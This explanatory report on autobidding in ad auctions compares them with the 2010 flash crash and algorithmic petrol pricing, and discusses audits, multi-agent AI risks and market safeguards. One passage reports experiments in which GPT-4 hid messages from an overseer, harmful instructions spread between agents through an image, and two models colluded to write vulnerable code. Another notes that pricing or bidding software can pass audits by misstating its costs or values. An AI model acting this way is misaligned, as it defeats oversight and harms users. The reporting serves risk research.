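Existing public datasets are not enough to show how well the models match real ad markets. *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2014) describes the first public dataset for real-time bidding, which came from a 2013 competition run by the Chinese firm iPinYou. It contains real bids, clicks and sales, but only from one DSP. BAT, a newer dataset from the classified ads site Avito, covers millions of auctions, but *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that it contains aggregated statistics rather than a record of each auction.

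Platforms that supply the autobidder already have much of the missing information, because they store each campaign's budget, target, predicted values and bid multiplier. An advertiser's stated target may not reflect what the advertiser wants, but it defines the autobidder's objective. Outside researchers could therefore learn a lot from these records without inferring values from bids.

To look for cycles, researchers would need every competing campaign's multiplier at each update, along with traffic and prices. They could then check whether one campaign's changes regularly follow another's. An experiment would be more convincing. A platform could use budget splitting to create several copies of a market with the same software, then start one copy with slightly higher multipliers. If the market is stable, the difference should fade. If that copy moves much further from the others than they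 move from each other, small disturbances are growing.

Researchers could use the same copies to test for fragility. They could make one campaign overestimate its values tenfold, under a strict spending limit, and measure how much its rivals' bids and costs change. They would also need to know which campaigns share bidding software, to compare a fault in one of those campaigns with a fault in all of them.

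*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes auditing sellers' pricing software for collusion by measuring calibrated regret, which is stricter than ordinary regret. Ordinary regret compares a seller's results with what one fixed price would have achieved over the whole period. Calibrated regret compares each price the seller used with the alternatives on the occasions when the seller used it. The stricter measure matters because, according to Hartline, Wang and Zhang's *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), a competitor can manipulate software with low ordinary regret into charging high prices.

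A similar audit could work for bidders. For example, the two Q-learning programs that both bid 0.30 could each have gained 0.30 more per auction by bidding slightly higher. That gives each a calibrated regret of at least 0.30, enough to fail a strict audit. But the audit needs enough data to estimate what other bids would have earned, and software may have to collect some of that data specifically for the audit.

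Hartline and colleagues also show that a seller's software can pass an audit by pretending to have higher costs. The equivalent for a bidder would be pretending that impressions are worth less to it than they are. This would be harder if auditors could compare the autobidder's stored value predictions with actual sales.

Platforms could protect advertisers' secrets by running researchers' code on their own servers and releasing only the results. Auditing the open web is harder because exchanges hold the bids and DSPs hold the budgets, so auditors would have to match their records auction by auction.

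## How far do the findings apply to other markets of AI agents?

The findings about ad auctions apply best to markets with an operator, strict budgets and goods that buyers use up immediately. They apply less well to markets where agents can resell what they buy, and even less well to general agents that can talk to each other and act outside the market. Two other heavily automated markets, stock trading and petrol retailing, have had problems that nobody has documented among autobidders.

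### Which risks have ad auctions shown?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would leave at least one of them better off and none worse off. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as rivals keeping prices high.

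Rival advertisers don't share a goal, so miscoordination in ad markets mostly involves programs that serve the same advertiser. In 2022, for example, ToneDen's software apparently misread Facebook's budget figures.

The earlier example of price floors set from past bids is a case of conflict. The slot goes unsold while the airline underbids to bring the floor down, although both sides would have gained from a sale at $5. Real buyers did distrust changing floors, but there seem to be no published figures on how many sales this distrust prevented.

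The largest loss in the theory of autobidding doesn't count as conflict under this definition. When the airline spends its spare money on the running batch, almost half of the possible value is lost. But giving that batch to the shoe shop would leave the airline worse off by a cent of value. A definition based on each agent's own goal can therefore exclude a large loss to the market as a whole.

Bidding programs have learned to collude only in simulations. The field evidence on agencies that bid for several rivals is indirect, and it concerns each agency coordinating its own clients' bids.

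Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Evidence from ad markets |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | Field: Google's exchange could see the best rival bid before making its own |
| Network effects | Faults spread between connected agents, or hit similar agents together | Field: faults in a platform's software affected many campaigns at once |
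| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | No direct evidence |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' reactions to each other cause cycles or chaos | Field for cycles, models only for chaos |
| Commitment and trust | Agents miss gains because they can't rely on promises | Field: buyers doubted that exchanges charged true second prices |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that no member has | No known case |
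| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new ways to attack them | No known attack that spread between advertising agents |

The field evidence for cycles comes from early search auctions, where people may have made some of the bid changes themselves.

### Advertising in the research on AI agents

Hammond and colleagues briefly discuss autobidders in a passage on cycles. They cite Paes Leme and colleagues' finding that bids in second-price auctions may never settle, and conclude that the auction then stops rewarding honest bids. But autobidders with return targets often bid above their values even in a stable market, so instability is not the only reason honest bids go unrewarded.

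In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) ask how separate a market of AI agents should be from the rest of the economy. They call such a market permeable if trouble inside it can spread outside. They expect a large and highly permeable market to emerge by accident unless somebody designs an alternative.

They draw their main warning from the stock market, but they also describe a design based on advertising. Agent Exchange is an early framework in which AI agents compete for work in auctions inspired by real-time ad bidding. One part turns a person's goal into tasks, another tracks what each agent can do, a third organises agents into teams that take part in the auctions, and a fourth works out how much credit the sources of data deserve.

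Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. Ideally, no user would then prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own. The researchers acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid better.

Another difficulty, seen in research on autobidders, is that even equally capable agents can get very unequal results. Second-price auctions can have several equilibria, and in the earlier example with two bidders and two items, one bidder can win both. First-price rules might be safer for such a market, because agents that have budgets and each use a single multiplier then have essentially one equilibrium.

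### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Hammond and colleagues put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Staff from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and released their final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

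They traced the crash to a large sale of E-Minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. A mutual fund was selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A sale of that size would usually take five hours, according to a New York Times article summarised in Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, but this one took 20 minutes.

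High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were soon selling too. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., the combined selling pushed the futures down by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The high-frequency traders then began passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves, which added to the trading volume but brought in no lasting buyers.

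The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Suppose traders exchange 100,000 contracts in one minute, and the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by trading with each other, the program sells 18,000, although nobody new wants to buy. Its extra sales lower the price and add to the volume, so it sells still more.

An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. Many individual shares had a separate shortage of buyers.

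Not everyone accepts the official explanation. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported doubts within the industry about the role of high-frequency traders. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed E-Mini trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on the previous three days. It describes a large but brief imbalance between longer-term sellers and buyers, which other traders absorbed only at far lower prices. If the study is right, testing each high-frequency program beforehand would probably have found nothing unusual.

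Budget pacing normally lowers bids when prices rise, so it has the opposite effect from the fund's program. An ad market would behave more like the stock market in the 2010 crash if many campaigns increased their spending whenever the market became busier, whatever the price.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected stations' margins, roughly the pump price minus the wholesale price.

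The researchers didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing patterns that suggested adoption. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became widely available. Simply comparing margins could mislead, because a station might adopt the software when its local market is already changing. To reduce this problem, they used decisions at each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt.

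Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. The increase was 9% in Assad's 2020 working paper, an early version of the study. In areas with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if one station adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did. For a station with a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2 cents to the pump price, which few drivers would notice.

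The results for areas with two stations are the most revealing. If the software had only helped stations learn what their customers would pay, stations whose rival did not adopt it should also have gained, and so should stations with no rivals nearby.

Hammond and colleagues think the results strongly suggest that the algorithms adapted in order to collude. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, write more cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition". The study has no direct evidence of wrongdoing by software suppliers or petrol brands. If both stations in an area bought the same software, the software's design could also explain the higher margins, even if neither program had learned anything about the other.

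It is probably harder for autobidders to keep bids low than for petrol stations to keep prices high. Petrol stations face the same neighbours every day and can see their prices, whereas a DSP usually can't see rival bids and its competitors change from one impression to the next. Publishers' sales agents might be more like petrol stations, especially if they could see the prices that other publishers charge in direct deals.

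### Why ad auctions may understate the danger

| | Ad auctions | Stocks and futures | Petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers resell? | Not once the ad appears | Yes, almost instantly | Rarely |
| Can rivals see each other's prices? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Who can stop trading? | The platform or exchange | The exchange | No single operator |
| Clearest problem | Overspending after software faults | The 2010 crash | Higher margins after adoption |

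In markets where agents can resell what they buy, losses can spread in a way that they can't in ad auctions. If traders who hold a future sell it when its price falls, to avoid further losses, the price falls again. An advertiser can't resell an impression, so overpaying for one affects other advertisers only through the auctions it wins and the money they have left to spend.

Budgets also stop many failures in advertising. An advertiser can usually lose no more than its budget and whatever extra its platform allows. Pricing software has no such limit. Hammond and colleagues recount how, in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both had raised their price for a biology textbook to $24 million. A budget would not have stopped them, because the price could keep rising without anyone buying the book.

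An ad platform can switch off its own faulty bidder and refund its customers. Cancelling a stock trade is harder, because it takes money or shares from another trader, who may already have sold the shares. When agents from two companies deal directly with each other, there may be no operator to step in.

Autobidders may also be too simple to tell us much about general agents. An autobidder does little except adjust numbers, whereas a general agent can send messages, follow instructions it finds in a document, and share a task with other agents. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments in which these abilities caused problems:

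- GPT-4 sent hidden messages to another model, and an equally capable overseer failed to notice 26% of the time.
- In a network of up to a million agents, harmful instructions in a single image spread from one agent to the next.
- A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with its safeguards removed succeeded in 43% of attempts to write vulnerable code together. Each succeeded less than 3% of the time alone.

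The language models in these experiments were much weaker than today's. Ad auctions provide no evidence about such risks, because autobidders can't do any of these things.

More capable agents could also avoid some failures. A more general program might have noticed the falling price in 2010 and stopped selling. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that communicate well to avoid many kinds of miscoordination, except where they must decide too quickly to discuss.

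Some findings from ad auctions should hold however capable the bidders are. In second-price auctions, the proof that an equilibrium loses at most half of the possible value relies on the payment rule and the bidders' constraints, so it would apply equally to language models with the same budgets and return targets. The low bids in Q-learning experiments depend much more on how the programs learn, so they are a poor basis for predicting what other agents will do.

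### The case for well-designed markets

The record of ad auctions also supports a more hopeful view. Software has bid for ads for more than twenty years without a known market-wide crash. The worst known failures began with a fault or a mistake at one company, and that company could usually stop them.

Companies have also replaced rules that worked badly. Search engines dropped the pricing rule under which Overture's bids had cycled, and display exchanges later dropped second-price rules. This suggests that a market of simple, selfish programs can work reasonably well if its rules are good and someone can change them. Central control isn't always better, either. Tomašev and colleagues cite a traffic-control study in which the best overall result required competition between independent decision-makers.

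However, a market can be orderly and still work badly. Petrol prices didn't crash or swing wildly after stations adopted pricing software, and it took a careful statistical study to find the higher margins. Similar problems in ad auctions would be harder to spot, because outsiders can't see the bids.

Twenty years is also too short to rule out rare disasters. If a market-wide crash had a 14% chance each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in twenty years. Bidding software has changed so much in that time that the early years provide little information about today's risk.

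### Which safeguards would work elsewhere?

Hard spending limits are easy to apply to any agent that buys things if separate software enforces them, but they mainly protect the agent's owner. The fund in 2010 had set a limit of 75,000 contracts, but this did not protect other investors from the effects of such rapid selling. A trading agent therefore also needs limits on how much it can trade per minute and on the worst price it can accept.

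Spending limits don't restrain an agent that sets prices. Requiring a person to approve any price outside a normal range would have caught the $24 million textbook, but probably not an extra 2 cents on a litre of petrol.

Trading halts work best where one operator runs the market and can recognise an abnormal price. Two weeks after the 2010 crash, the SEC said it was working with exchanges on automatic pauses for individual stocks whose prices moved too far. Abnormal ad prices are harder to recognise because each impression is different and demand rises sharply near holidays. A platform could instead watch for campaigns that suddenly spend many times their usual amount.

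A halt also does more harm in some markets than in others. An investor can sell a share five minutes later, but an ad slot is worthless once the reader has left. So if only one bidder is faulty, an ad platform should freeze that bidder and let the others continue. If the fault is in software they all share, the platform may have to stop the whole auction.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar system for agent markets in general. Automated overseers would watch for unusual activity, and a second automated layer could temporarily freeze accounts or transactions while it gathered evidence. People would review only the most difficult or important cases. The system depends on reliable records of what each agent did and someone with the authority to freeze accounts. Agents that trade across several markets could move to another market when one stops.

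Limits on the speed of adjustment can prevent programs from overreacting. Hammond and colleagues suggest limiting how often agents update what they have learned, limiting the size of each update, and controlling whether agents update at the same time. Smaller updates would stop the chaos in the two-bidder market described earlier, but not the three-bidder cycle. Small random changes to bids can also steady some markets, at least in theory and simulations.

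A speed limit should not loosen as the market gets busier. The fund's program had a limit in a sense, because it aimed for 9% of trading volume, but it could sell faster whenever other traders became more active. Selling 75,000 contracts over five hours averages 250 a minute, while selling them in 20 minutes averages 3,750. A fixed limit per minute would have stayed the same regardless of trading volume.

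Slower price adjustment might also make it harder to keep prices high. If a petrol station cuts its price and its rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the station gains few customers and has little reason to try again. If the rival has to wait until the next day, the cut is more worthwhile. But every program would also respond more slowly to real changes in costs or demand.

Another idea is to change the size of the steps in which prices can move, but Hammond and colleagues are inconsistent about whether larger or smaller steps would help. They cite a 2022 study by Cartea and colleagues in one place as showing that larger steps can obstruct collusion, and in another to support making the steps smaller. A market operator would have to test such a rule in its own market before relying on it.

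Disclosure after each auction is the hardest safeguard to apply in other markets, because its effect depends on what the agents do with the information. Learning the lowest winning bid made Q-learning programs compete, but it did not stop GPT-4 from bidding low. German petrol stations could all see their rivals' prices, but margins still rose. Giving detailed records to an auditor, or publishing them after a delay, would give rivals less information to coordinate with.

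Agents also need to hide some information from the other side of a deal. Tomašev and colleagues recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an agent prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. A buyer's agent could use one to show that it has enough money for a purchase while keeping its total budget secret.
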